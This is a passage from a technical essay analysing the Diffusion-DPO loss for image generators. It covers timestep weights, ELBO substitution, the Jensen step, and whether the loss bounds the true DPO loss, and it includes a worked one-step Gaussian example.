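| The example, scale 2,500 | 7.5 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 1.4 |

The loss would also be 0.049 if the trained model's errors were 0.103 on the winner and 0.113 on the loser. The trained model would then be worse than the reference model at denoising both images, but the difference of differences would still be −0.003.

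In *Linear-DPO*, Li and colleagues give the example of a scale of 2,500 for a model with 1,000 timesteps. At that scale, a difference of 0.003 in the errors reduces a draw's weight almost to zero, and the same difference in the other direction raises it nearly to the maximum of 2,500. They say this volatility is why existing methods need gradient clipping and very small learning rates, around $10^{-8}$, to keep training stable.

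## The timestep weights the derivation implies and those used in practice

That example uses a scale of 2,500 at every timestep, whereas the derivation gives each timestep its own weight $w_t$, which produces a quite different loss. Whether the constant scale is defensible depends on which parts of the derivation one wants to keep.

### The weight in terms of signal and noise

The formula for $w_t$ becomes simpler when one writes it with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares how much of a noisy version comes from the image with how much comes from the noise:

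$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Take one KL term from the ELBO, and let $\hat x_0$ be the clean image that the network's noise guess implies. Shi and Titsias (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives*, use a common convention in which the model's denoising step is the forward distribution with $\hat x_0$ in place of $x_0$. With $\kappa_t = \mathrm{SNR}(t)/\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)$, both Gaussians then have variance $(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})(1-\kappa_t)$, and their means differ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(1-\kappa_t)(x_0-\hat x_0)$. Dividing the squared distance between the means by twice this variance gives

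$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)\,(1-\kappa_t)\,\|x_0-\hat x_0\|^2 = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)-\mathrm{SNR}(t)\big)\|x_0-\hat x_0\|^2$$

The squared error in the noise is $\mathrm{SNR}(t)$ times the squared error in the image, so the weight on the denoising error is

$$w_t = \frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)} - 1\right)$$

On Ho and colleagues' linear schedule with 1,000 timesteps, this gives:

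| Timestep | SNR | Derived weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 530 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 0.010 |
| 350 | 0.40 | 0.0050 |
| 500 | 0.085 | 0.0055 |
| 1000 | 0.00004 | 0.010 |

The weight is large where a step removes a large fraction of the noise that is left. Going from step 2 to step 1 removes more than half of it, so a poor guess there costs a lot of likelihood, even though no viewer could see the difference between the two images. Steps 2 to 100 are a tenth of the schedule and have about 39% of the total weight. (At $t=1$ the formula gives infinity, because the clean image contains no noise. Setting the reverse variance to $1-\alpha_t$ instead gives 0.5 there and 0.27 at step 2, and makes almost no difference from step 100 on.)

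### A constant in its place

Published losses rarely use these values. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, write that earlier work ignored the weighting and treated it as a constant, and Li and colleagues, in *Linear-DPO*, also call it constant in practice. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) prints only beta, and *ColorFLUX* (2026) prints beta divided by two. Kim and colleagues drop the weight even when they restate a competing method, DSPO, and say they are following DSPO in doing so. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, at least in its written formula, because it keeps a general weight for each timestep when restating the Diffusion-DPO loss.

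With a constant weight, the surrogate margin compares unweighted sums of denoising errors. The margin is then no longer a difference of standard ELBOs, so the exact formula for its error in terms of ELBO gaps no longer applies. Replacing the derived weights with a constant raises the weight of an error at step 350, relative to one at step 2, by a factor of about 120.

One practical reason to prefer it is that the derived weights could let a few rare draws dominate training. *Soft-Min-SNR as a Smoothed KL* (2026) shows that, for an ordinary weighted loss with uniformly drawn timesteps, each timestep contributes to the average squared length of the gradient in proportion to the square of its weight. If the unweighted gradients were equally large at every timestep, steps 2 to 10 would account for about 84% of that average under the derived weights, even though only one draw in 111 lands on them.

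But one can avoid this and still keep the ELBO. The derived margin is a weighted sum over timesteps, so drawing each timestep with probability proportional to $w_t$ and using a constant scale gives the same margin on average. The departure from the derivation therefore comes from combining a constant scale with uniformly drawn timesteps.

### Weighted errors as ELBOs of noisy images

Most image generators were also trained with a constant weight. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) proves that some weighted denoising losses are ELBOs for noisy copies of the data, rather than for the data themselves. The proof is in continuous time, but the argument is easier to follow with a finite number of steps.

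Let $\omega_t$ be the weight in use divided by the derived weight, so that $\omega_t = 1$ everywhere gives the standard ELBO. Let $J_s$ be the part of the negative ELBO that comes from timesteps noisier than $s$:

$$J_s = \sum_{t=s+1}^{T} w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

If we treat the noisy image $x_s$ as the data, and run the reverse process only from pure noise down to level $s$, then $J_s$ is minus the average ELBO of $x_s$, up to a constant. Rearranging the weighted loss gives

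$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 = \sum_{s=0}^{T-1}(\omega_{s+1}-\omega_s)\,J_s, \qquad \omega_0 = 0$$

With three timesteps and relative weights 1, 2 and 4, the coefficients on the right are 1, 1 and 2. The loss is then a mixture of negative ELBOs, with one part for the clean image, one for the image after one noising step and two for the image after two. With relative weights 1, 4 and 2, the coefficients are 1, 3 and −2, and the negative coefficient means the loss is not a mixture. For the loss to be a mixture, the relative weight must never fall as the noise increases, which is Kingma and Gao's monotonicity condition.

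If the weighting met the condition, the surrogate margin in Diffusion-DPO would measure how much more training has raised the ELBOs of noisy copies of the winner than those of the loser, because the constants cancel between the trained model and the reference model. This differs from DPO on the original images because the noise removes fine differences between winner and loser. It could still be a reasonable objective, since people judging two images probably don't care about the details that the first few noising steps remove.

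Constant weighting of noise prediction fails the condition. On the linear schedule, its relative weight is proportional to $1/w_t$, which rises until about step 350 and then drops to half its peak by step 1000. The negative coefficients add up to about half as much as the positive ones. For the cosine schedule, a popular alternative, Kingma and Gao derive a relative weight of $\mathrm{sech}(\lambda/2)$, where $\lambda$ is the log SNR. This weight peaks where signal and noise are equal and falls on both sides, so constant weighting fails on this schedule too.

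The failure removes the guarantee that the weighted sum bounds an average log-likelihood of noisy images. Every denoising error still has a positive weight, however, so training never rewards worse denoising of the winner at any noise level. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) goes through the proof slowly and extends it to weightings that are not monotonic. The constant weighting on the linear schedule would also need only a modest repair, a gradual increase in the weights after step 350 to about double at step 1000.

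In ordinary training, how much breaking the condition harms image quality seems to depend on the model. Kingma and Gao tried five monotonic weightings in place of the constant noise-prediction weight on 64 by 64 ImageNet photographs. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The best weighting lowered FID from 1.85 to 1.68, while the worst raised it to 1.94. Shi and Titsias found a much larger effect in masked diffusion models, which hide parts of an image instead of adding Gaussian noise. The standard ELBO gave an FID of 6.84, a weighting adapted from constant noise prediction gave 11.14, and their best monotonic weighting gave 2.96 with a network of the same size.

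These experiments measure the image quality of models trained from scratch, and a weighting that improves image quality may not rank preference pairs well. Shi and Titsias also prove that monotonic weightings give tighter bounds than the standard ELBO on the distance between model and data, but their proof averages over the whole data distribution, while DPO needs the margin for each individual pair. The closest experimental comparison of weightings as likelihood estimates comes from reinforcement learning and is covered in its own section below.

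### A penalty that varies by timestep

The constant has another possible defence, which keeps the trajectory version of DPO and gives up the single beta. Suppose that the penalty for leaving the reference model has its own strength $\beta_t$ at each denoising step. Let $V_t(x_t)$ be the best expected reward, net of the remaining penalties, that any model can achieve from $x_t$ onward, so that $V_0 = R$. The best denoising step then satisfies

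$$\beta_t\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} = V_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) - V_t(x_t)$$

and in the sum over all steps the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_t\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} = R(c, x_0) - V_T(x_T)$$

When a sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the starting noise barely affects the final image. $V_T$ is therefore almost the same for every $x_T$ and nearly cancels between winner and loser. The reward is then a sum of log-ratios, as in the original derivation, except that each log-ratio has its own coefficient. Choosing $\beta_t$ proportional to $1/w_t$ makes $\beta_t w_t$ constant, and the later steps of the derivation then lead to the published loss.

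This seems to me the better defence.

It does change the problem that training solves, though. The optimum is no longer the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and a given KL divergence from the reference is penalized about 120 times as heavily at step 350 as at step 2. The model can therefore depart from the reference in fine detail much more than a uniform penalty would allow.

An experiment with flow matching suggests that the shape of this penalty matters. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion in which the noisy image is $(1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) derives a coefficient of $\beta(1-t)^2$ on the velocity errors. The paper reports that this coefficient degraded alignment, causing visual artifacts and reward hacking (high scores without the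 quality the scores should track), so it uses a constant $\beta$ instead.

The rejected schedule, $(1-t)^2$, is equivalent to a constant weight on noise errors, because $(1-t)^2$ converts a squared velocity error into a squared noise error. The paper therefore compares two constant weights, one on noise errors and one on velocity errors, rather than a derived weight and a constant one. Dividing each schedule's velocity-error weight by the ELBO's, $(1-t)/t$, gives a relative weight of $t(1-t)$ for the rejected schedule and $t/(1-t)$ for its replacement. The rejected schedule's relative weight falls to zero at the noisy end, where the model could drift from the reference with almost no penalty. The replacement's rises throughout and meets Kingma and Gao's condition. The paper contrasts its result with diffusion models, where the result may differ because the relative weight on the linear diffusion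 schedule only halves at the noisy end.

For flow matching, the derivation does not give a single weight. Li and colleagues' *Linear-DPO* derives a weight that depends on how much noise one assumes the sampler adds at each step, and its smallest possible value is $(1-t)/t$.

### A separate sigmoid for every timestep

Both defences concern a weighted sum over timesteps. But the Jensen step, as the earlier example with two draws showed, gives each timestep its own sigmoid factor in place of a shared one. Write $s_t$ for the full scale at a timestep, which is $\beta T w_t$ in the derivation and a constant in practice. Let $\delta_t$ be how much more the trained model has reduced its error on the winner than on the loser, relative to the reference model. The gradient is then

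$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_t\,\sigma(-s_t\delta_t)\,\nabla_\theta(e^w_\theta-e^l_\theta)\big]$$

so the effective weight of a timestep is $s_t\,\sigma(-s_t\delta_t)$, which changes as training proceeds. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), on a video generator, gives a factor of the same form for its DPO gradient.

The scale now works as an inverse temperature: the larger it is, the more abruptly the sigmoid switches from full influence to none. Raising it can therefore reduce a timestep's influence:

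| Scale | Effective weight at the start | Effective weight when $\delta_t = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 189 |
| 1,300 | 650 | 278 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 33 |

For any positive difference in errors, the effective weight is highest when the margin is about 1.3. A timestep with ten times the scale starts with ten times the influence, but its gradient fades at a tenth of the difference. Li and colleagues object that one coefficient sets both the size of the updates and how soon they stop. They also argue that the sigmoid suits image generators poorly because its gradient fades early, leaving fine details under-refined.

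At the start of training, every factor is 0.5 and the gradient is half that of the weighted sum, so Kingma and Gao's interpretation applies to it, though less and less as training proceeds. Kingma and Gao also showed that in ordinary diffusion training, how often each noise level is sampled affects only the variance of the estimate, as long as the weights compensate. In Diffusion-DPO the compensating weight goes inside the sigmoid, so the sampling frequency changes the loss itself. Drawing timesteps in proportion to $w_t$ would therefore preserve the ELBO margin but change the amount that the Jensen step adds, which the next section examines.

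### Unequal rewards across timesteps

If $\delta_t$ were about the same size at every noise level, a constant scale would make all timesteps lose influence on training at about the same rate. Kang and colleagues tested this assumption on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They divided the timesteps into ten intervals and drew 500 image pairs for each from the validation set of Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of human choices between generated images. They then averaged the size of the reward in each interval, where an image's reward is the reference model's denoising error minus the trained model's.

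The rewards varied across timesteps and were small at the noisiest ones, which the paper calls early because generation begins there. This is to be expected, since both models can predict the noise well when the input is almost all noise, leaving little room for their errors to differ. With a constant scale, the factor stays near 0.5 at these steps but can saturate at less noisy ones. Kang and colleagues trained the measured model with their own method, which updates the reference model during training, so the pattern may differ somewhat under plain Diffusion-DPO.

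To compensate, they made the weight larger at noisier steps, setting it to 1 plus a multiple of the normalized value of $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}$. They also tried drawing noisy steps more often, and periodically copying the trained model into the reference model with a limit on how far the reference may drift. For each version they report how often automatic scorers preferred its images to those of the untuned model, averaged over five scorers:

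| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.38% |
| With noisy steps drawn more often | 67.82% |
| With an updated reference model | 76.84% |
| With both changes | 76.95% |
| With both changes and larger weights at noisy steps | 78.83% |

The new weights added 1.9 points, and all five scorers' win rates rose. The gain is modest, since each rate comes from 2,500 images and has a sampling error of up to about one point. Kang and colleagues did not test the new weights on plain Diffusion-DPO, so the table does not show their separate effect.

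Updating the reference model helped far more. Kang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, but reduced saturation could also explain it, because copying the trained model into the reference sets every $\delta_t$ back to zero and restores every sigmoid factor to 0.5. Saturation probably isn't the full explanation, however. Reducing the scale from 5,000 to 1,000 at all timesteps should also have delayed saturation, but it barely changed the average win rate of plain Diffusion-DPO.

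The same paper reports how often the winner had a higher reward than the loser on 5,000 validation pairs: 48% for the public Diffusion-DPO checkpoint, no better than guessing, and 60% for the full new method. So the quantity inside the sigmoid can fail to rank held-out pairs correctly even in a model whose images improved. The 60% reflects all three changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

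Kang and colleagues also estimated how far the models had moved from the original at each noise level. Sampling noisy timesteps more often made the model diverge sharply at those timesteps. Adding the larger weights reduced this divergence, even though the win rate rose. A weight that only amplified the gradient would have increased the divergence. The result fits a weight that acts as an inverse temperature, where a larger weight lets a timestep reach its target margin with a smaller change in the model.

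## Is the loss still a bound on the DPO loss?

Several papers present the Diffusion-DPO loss as an upper bound on the objective it replaces. If it bounded the DPO loss, a low value would guarantee a DPO loss at least as low, even though nobody can compute the DPO loss during training. *PopAlign* (2024) starts with an objective that averages over the model's own posterior and derives the tractable version by Jensen's inequality alone. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) applies Jensen's inequality, then replaces the posterior with the forward process, but keeps the inequality sign. *Linear-DPO* replaces the posterior first, so its upper bound applies only to the loss that results from the replacement.

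The Jensen step is a valid inequality, but the steps before it can raise or lower the margin, so the final loss can lie above or below the DPO loss. *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Kawata, Oko et al., 2025) reports a measured case where the supposed upper bound was lower than the DPO loss.

### The trajectory margin

The margin changes even before anyone replaces the posterior. As the derivation showed, averaging the trajectory log-ratio over the model's own posterior gives the image's log-likelihood ratio plus a KL divergence between the posteriors of the trained and reference models. With $K(x_0)$ for that divergence, subtracting the loser's average from the winner's gives

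$$\text{trajectory margin} = \text{margin} + K(x^w_0) - K(x^l_0)$$

Each average is at least as large as the log-likelihood ratio it stands for, but the difference between two overestimates can be too large or too small. The trajectory loss is below the DPO loss if training has changed the paths to the winner more than the paths to the loser, and above it in the opposite case.

The inequality between the image penalty and the trajectory penalty doesn't show that the loss is still a bound on the DPO loss. It compares two reinforcement learning objectives for the same model. The DPO loss comes from solving one of those objectives for its optimum and substituting the solution into the Bradley–Terry formula, and an inequality between the objectives doesn't imply one between the resulting losses.

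### Two of the four ELBOs have the wrong sign

After the posterior substitution, the surrogate margin adds two ELBOs (the trained model's for the winner and the reference model's for the loser) and subtracts the other two. Since an ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood it replaces, the added terms can only make the margin too small, and the subtracted terms can only make it too large. An image's gap growth, $G_\theta(x_0) - G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)$, is the change in its ELBO gap during training. By the error formula from the derivation, the surrogate margin exceeds the true margin by the loser's gap growth minus the winner's. When the loser's gap grows more, the surrogate margin is therefore too large, and $\mathcal{L}_q$, the loss with ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods, is lower than the true DPO loss.

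A weaker inequality does survive. The slope of $-\log\sigma$ is never steeper than 1, so an error in the margin changes the loss by at most beta times that error. For each pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \leq \mathcal{L}_q + \beta\,\max\big(0,\ \text{loser's gap growth} - \text{winner's gap growth}\big)$$

The same holds if the final loss replaces $\mathcal{L}_q$, since the Jensen step can only raise the loss. But the correction depends on gaps that nobody computes during training, so a falling loss curve guarantees nothing about the DPO loss. A true upper bound would need upper bounds on the likelihoods in the two subtracted terms. *SPG* (2025) uses an estimate of such a bound for rejected text.

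When the reference model has no gap, its posterior is the same as the forward process, and the ELBOs and the trajectory averages err in opposite directions:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\ \leq\ \log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)}\ \leq\ \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right]$$

So the substitution replaces an overestimate of each image's log-ratio with an underestimate. An underestimate would be enough for a method that only raised the likelihood of good images, because raising a lower bound raises the minimum value the likelihood can have. But DPO also has to lower the likelihood of bad images, and lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the likelihood falls.

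*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids the substitution by defining an image's reward as the average of a trajectory reward over the forward process instead of over the model's posterior. The loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ then follows exactly, and the final loss is an upper bound on it. However, $\mathcal{L}_q$ is no longer the DPO loss on images. The model can satisfy the new objective by changing its trajectories, which image labelers never see.

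### How much the Jensen step adds

Let $M$ be the margin from a single random draw of timestep and noise, with beta and all other factors included, and let $m$ be its average. The Jensen step replaces $-\log\sigma(m)$ by the average of $-\log\sigma(M)$. The second derivative of $-\log\sigma$ at $u$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which never exceeds $1/4$. Taylor's theorem therefore gives, with $f = -\log\sigma$,

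$$f(M) \leq f(m) + f'(m)(M-m) + \tfrac18(M-m)^2$$

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

$$0\ \leq\ \mathbb{E}[f(M)] - f(m)\ \leq\ \tfrac18\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

In the earlier example, with two equally likely margins of 4 and −2, the average loss was 1.07 and the loss at the average margin was 0.31. The difference is 0.76. The variance is 9, so the limit is 1.125. (Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, bound the corresponding Monte Carlo bias by the standard deviation, which would be 3 here. Their limit is the looser one whenever the standard deviation is below 8.)

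At the start of training every draw has a margin of zero, so the Jensen step adds nothing. Its effect grows as the trained model moves away from the reference. The variance of the margin grows with the square of the scale. At a scale of 2,500, a standard deviation of 0.001 in the difference of errors becomes 2.5 in the margin, and the upper limit on the added loss is 0.78. That is more than the loss at the start of training, so the Jensen step can matter a great deal at realistic scales.

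The direction of the gradient might still be unaffected. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge and colleagues, 2025) argues something similar for a reinforcement learning method that estimates a likelihood ratio by exponentiating a difference of denoising errors. By Jensen's inequality, an estimate from one draw is too high on average, but the paper argues that the direction of the update is right because the gradient of the denoising error is itself unbiased.

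But each draw's gradient is multiplied by its own ratio. Unless the ratio is the same for every draw, as it is at the start of an update, draws with high ratios get more weight, which can change the direction of the average gradient. In Diffusion-DPO, the factor $\sigma(-M)$ can also change its direction.

### A one-step Gaussian example

All of these quantities can be worked out for a model with one timestep and one number in place of an image. Let the forward process and the model be

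$$q(x_1\mid x_0) = \mathcal{N}(0.6\,x_0,\ 0.64), \qquad p(x_1) = \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1) = \mathcal{N}(\theta x_1,\ 0.64)$$

and let the reference model have $\theta = 0.6$. It generates a standard Gaussian, and by Bayes' rule its posterior over $x_1$ is exactly $q$. The reference therefore has no ELBO gap for any $x_0$, which is the most favourable case for Diffusion-DPO.

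For general $\theta$, the model generates a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\theta^2 + 0.64$. Let $D$ be the winner's squared value minus the loser's. The normalizing constants cancel between winner and loser, so

$$\text{margin} = \frac{D}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta^2+0.64}\right)$$

For the surrogate margin, average the squared error of the denoising step over the forward process:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(x_0-\theta x_1)^2\big] = (1-0.6\,\theta)^2x_0^2 + 0.64\,\theta^2$$

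The last term is the same for both images and cancels too. Subtracting the reference model's value, for which $(1-0.36)^2 = 0.4096$, and dividing by $2\times0.64$ gives

$$\text{surrogate margin} = D\;\frac{0.4096 - (1-0.6\,\theta)^2}{1.28}$$

Both margins are zero at the reference, $\theta = 0.6$. Their slopes with respect to $\theta$ are $\theta D/(\theta^2+0.64)^2$ and $0.9375\,(1-0.6\,\theta)D$, which both equal $0.6D$ there. The first small training step on $\mathcal{L}_q$ is therefore the same as DPO's.

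Now suppose the winner is 0, the loser is 1 and beta is 1, so $D = -1$. The final column below includes the Jensen step and uses the same noise for the winner and the loser, as in the earlier pseudocode.

| $\theta$ | Variance of outputs | True margin | Surrogate margin | DPO loss | $\mathcal{L}_q$ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (reference) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
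| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.185 | 0.205 | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.599 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.281 | 0.461 | 0.562 | 0.489 | 0.516 |
| −0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.693 | 0.281 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 9.64 | −0.448 | 0.180 | 0.942 | 0.607 | 1.47 |

The true optimum for this pair is $\theta = 0$, where the outputs cluster as tightly around the winner as this model allows, and gradient descent on the DPO loss would stop there. The surrogate margin keeps growing as $\theta$ becomes negative, so descent on $\mathcal{L}_q$ continues past the optimum.

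At $\theta = -0.6$ the model again generates a standard Gaussian, as the reference does. It now produces outputs with the opposite sign to $x_1$, but since $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, the outputs have the same distribution as before. The forward process noises the loser, 1, to values around 0.6. From there the trained model predicts a negative output, so its denoising error on the loser is large. The loser's ELBO therefore drops by 1.125 and $\mathcal{L}_q$ falls from 0.69 to 0.28, even though the loser's likelihood hasn't changed.

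The Jensen step doesn't restore the bound. At $\theta = -0.6$, the single-draw margin is Gaussian with mean 1.125 and variance 2.25. By the variance bound, the final loss is at most $0.281 + 2.25/8 = 0.562$, and its actual value is 0.472, both below the DPO loss of 0.693. With winner and loser exchanged, the surrogate margin is −1.125 and $\mathcal{L}_q$ is 1.41, while the DPO loss is still 0.693. So neither $\mathcal{L}_q$ nor the final loss is an upper or lower bound on the DPO loss in general.

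The trajectory margin is also wrong at this point, in the opposite direction. The trained model's posterior is centred at $-0.6\,x_0$ and the reference model's at $0.6\,x_0$, so the KL divergence between them is $1.125\,x_0^2$. The trajectory margin for the original pair is therefore −1.125. The posterior substitution changes it to +1.125, and the true value is 0.

At $\theta = 3$ the true margin is $0.448D$ and the surrogate margin is $-0.18D$, so they have opposite signs for every pair with different squared values. For winner 0 and loser 1, the model has become worse by the DPO loss and better by $\mathcal{L}_q$. The Jensen step helps here because the single-draw margins have a standard deviation of about 3.5, which raises the final loss to 1.47, so training would not favour this model. More generally, the Jensen step penalizes models whose margins vary a lot between draws. In this example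 it stops the descent near $\theta = -0.4$, short of $-0.6$ but still well past the optimum.

### Lowering a loser's ELBO without lowering its likelihood

The example has a general counterpart in the gradient. For one pair, with $\tilde m$ for the surrogate margin, following the negative gradient of $\mathcal{L}_q$ moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)\;\nabla_\theta\Big[\log p_\theta(x^w_0) - G_\theta(x^w_0) - \log p_\theta(x^l_0) + G_\theta(x^l_0)\Big]$$

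For the winner, the update can raise the likelihood or narrow the gap, and both are desirable. McAllister and colleagues similarly say that, for actions that turn out better than expected, raising the ELBO makes the action more likely and tightens the estimate. For the loser, the update can lower the likelihood, as intended, or widen the gap, which only makes the ELBO a worse estimate.

*GenPO++* (2026) derives the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where the ratio of exponentiated ELBOs equals the true likelihood ratio times $\exp(G_{\mathrm{old}} - G_{\mathrm{new}})$. For an action that did worse than expected, the extra gradient term pushes towards a larger gap $G$. If the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero, the update changes only the gap. In *DiPOD*, Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) call this cheating, because the model gets worse at denoising without reliably becoming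 less likely to produce the bad action.

The problem remains when the model takes many small denoising steps, as image generators do, instead of the single large step in the Gaussian example. At a given noise level, one can add a flow to the denoising drift that moves probability around without changing the density anywhere, just as stirring evenly mixed water leaves it evenly mixed. In the limit of many small steps, the model then generates the same distribution of images as before.

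The flow can be confined to the region where the loser's noisy versions lie. There it changes the average squared error by its own squared length plus a cross term. Reversing the flow flips the sign of the cross term, so at least one of the two directions must increase the loser's denoising error. At moderate noise levels the winner's noisy versions lie mostly elsewhere, so the winner's error barely changes. Choosing the direction that increases the loser's error therefore raises the surrogate margin without changing the generated images.

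This proves that such changes exist, but not that training finds them. A neural network shares its parameters across all images, so a change that damages its denoising around the loser will usually also alter what it generates. But the loss has no term that distinguishes a lower likelihood from a wider gap.

### How far small gaps protect the method

The usual defence is that the gaps of a well-trained model are small and largely cancel. For text, Zhu and colleagues argue that a well-trained model's ELBO has negligible bias when the steps are very small, and that the symmetric form of the loss and the smoothness of the sigmoid reduce the remaining error.

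Jiang and colleagues add that wherever the gap is zero, its gradient is also zero, because the gap can't be negative and so is at a minimum there. The gradients of the ELBO and the log-likelihood then agree, which is why the two slopes in the Gaussian example match at the reference. Near the reference, the error in the margin grows with the square of the change in parameters, while the margin itself grows in proportion to the change. The surrogate margin is less than 2% too large at $\theta = 0.5$, 11% too large at 0.3, and 64% too large at 0.

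The argument holds only if the reference model's gap is close to zero. If the gap is merely the same for both models, it cancels from the value of the margin but not from the gradient. Suppose the reference in the example had been $\theta = 2$, a poor match to the forward process. Both margins would again start at zero, but their slopes would be $0.09D$ and $-0.19D$, so the first step on $\mathcal{L}_q$ would go in the wrong direction.

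How small is the gap of a real model? For continuous-time diffusion there is a formula for its average over the data, given in both *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Implicit Nonlinear Diffusion Models* (2022):

$$\text{average gap} = \frac12\int_0^T g(t)^2\;\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big\|s_\theta(x_t,t) - \nabla\log p^\theta_t(x_t)\big\|^2\,dt$$

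The score of a density is the gradient of its logarithm, and a denoising network estimates the score of noisy images, up to a known factor. In the formula, $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate, $p^\theta_t$ is the density that the model's own reverse process produces at noise level $t$, $q_t$ is the distribution of noised data, and $g(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The gap therefore measures how far the network's estimate is from the score of the model's own density $p^\theta_t$, regardless of how good its images are.

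The first of those papers concludes that the gap is always positive for real data, because it could vanish only if every $p^\theta_t$ were Gaussian. This is correct but gives little indication of how large the gap is. The reverse process starts from an exact Gaussian, and only Gaussian data become exactly Gaussian after a finite amount of noise. With a typical noise schedule, the remaining difference between the noised data and a Gaussian is tiny.

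Ordinary training tends to make the whole gap small. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (2022) shows that the KL divergence from data to model over entire paths equals the divergence over finished images plus the average gap. Ordinary training lowers this sum, and since neither term can be negative, driving the sum to zero drives both to zero. Diffusion-DPO instead lowers a difference between two images, and nothing in that difference keeps the gaps small.

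The symmetry argument is even weaker. The symmetric form of the loss cancels any change in the gap that the winner and loser share. But the gradient pushes toward a narrower gap on the winner and a wider one on the loser, and these opposite changes add up instead of cancelling.

In *Tightening the Score Matching Gap for Diffusion Models*, Dupuis, Farghly and colleagues (2026) study the bound that the score error places on the distance between the model's distribution and the data. They describe its looseness as unpredictable, so a lower training loss need not mean a better model. They also prove that the bound cannot be improved in general. If the noising runs long enough, then under mild conditions, for any given output distribution, there is a network that produces it and for which the bound is almost tight.

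They do obtain tighter bounds for networks whose outputs don't change too abruptly. These bounds give less weight to errors at noisier steps, because later denoising steps pull nearby paths together and partly undo early mistakes. The ELBO counts those mistakes in full. If this carries over from averages to individual images, changes that preference training makes at noisy timesteps would lower ELBOs by more than they lower likelihoods. Constant timestep weights would widen that gap, since they give noisy steps much more influence than the derived weights do.

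A rough calculation shows how stable the gaps would have to be. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes a 512 by 512 image as 16,384 numbers. If the errors are averaged over those numbers, then 1,000 timesteps, a scale of 2,500 and a derived weight of about 0.005 imply a beta of about 0.03. The margin then shifts by 1 if the loser's gap grows by about 33 more than the winner's in units of log-likelihood, which is only 0.002 per number in the encoding. So a gap that is negligible by the usual measure of likelihood per dimension can still change which image the loss treats as better.

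## What a perfectly trained model would learn from this loss

A loss that is not a valid bound can still be minimized by the right model. Suppose training is ideal, meaning that the preference pairs cover every image, people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and the network can represent any function. The right model would then produce the distribution that solves the original problem, which is the reference model's image distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

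### The ideal trajectories

As the derivation showed, if the reward depends only on the final image, the best distribution over trajectories, $p^*$, multiplies the reference probability of every trajectory ending at $x_0$ by the same factor, $\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ is a normalizer. Its distribution over final images is the target distribution, so optimizing over trajectories instead of images introduces no error in principle.

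Replacing the model's posterior with the forward process also does no harm at this optimum. The log-ratio $\log p^*(x_{0:T})/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})$ equals $r(x_0)/\beta - \log Z$ on every trajectory ending at $x_0$, so its average is the same under both distributions. The surrogate margin then equals the true margin, and $p^*$ minimizes $\mathcal{L}_q$, the loss with ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods.

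But other models can minimize $\mathcal{L}_q$ as well. Take three equally good images, A, B and C, and a one-step model with two equally likely starting noises. The forward process sends every image to either noise with probability ½, and the reference model produces each image with probability 1/3 from either noise. Now consider a trained model with these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
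| From noise 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| From noise 2 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Images generated | 39% | 31% | 31% |

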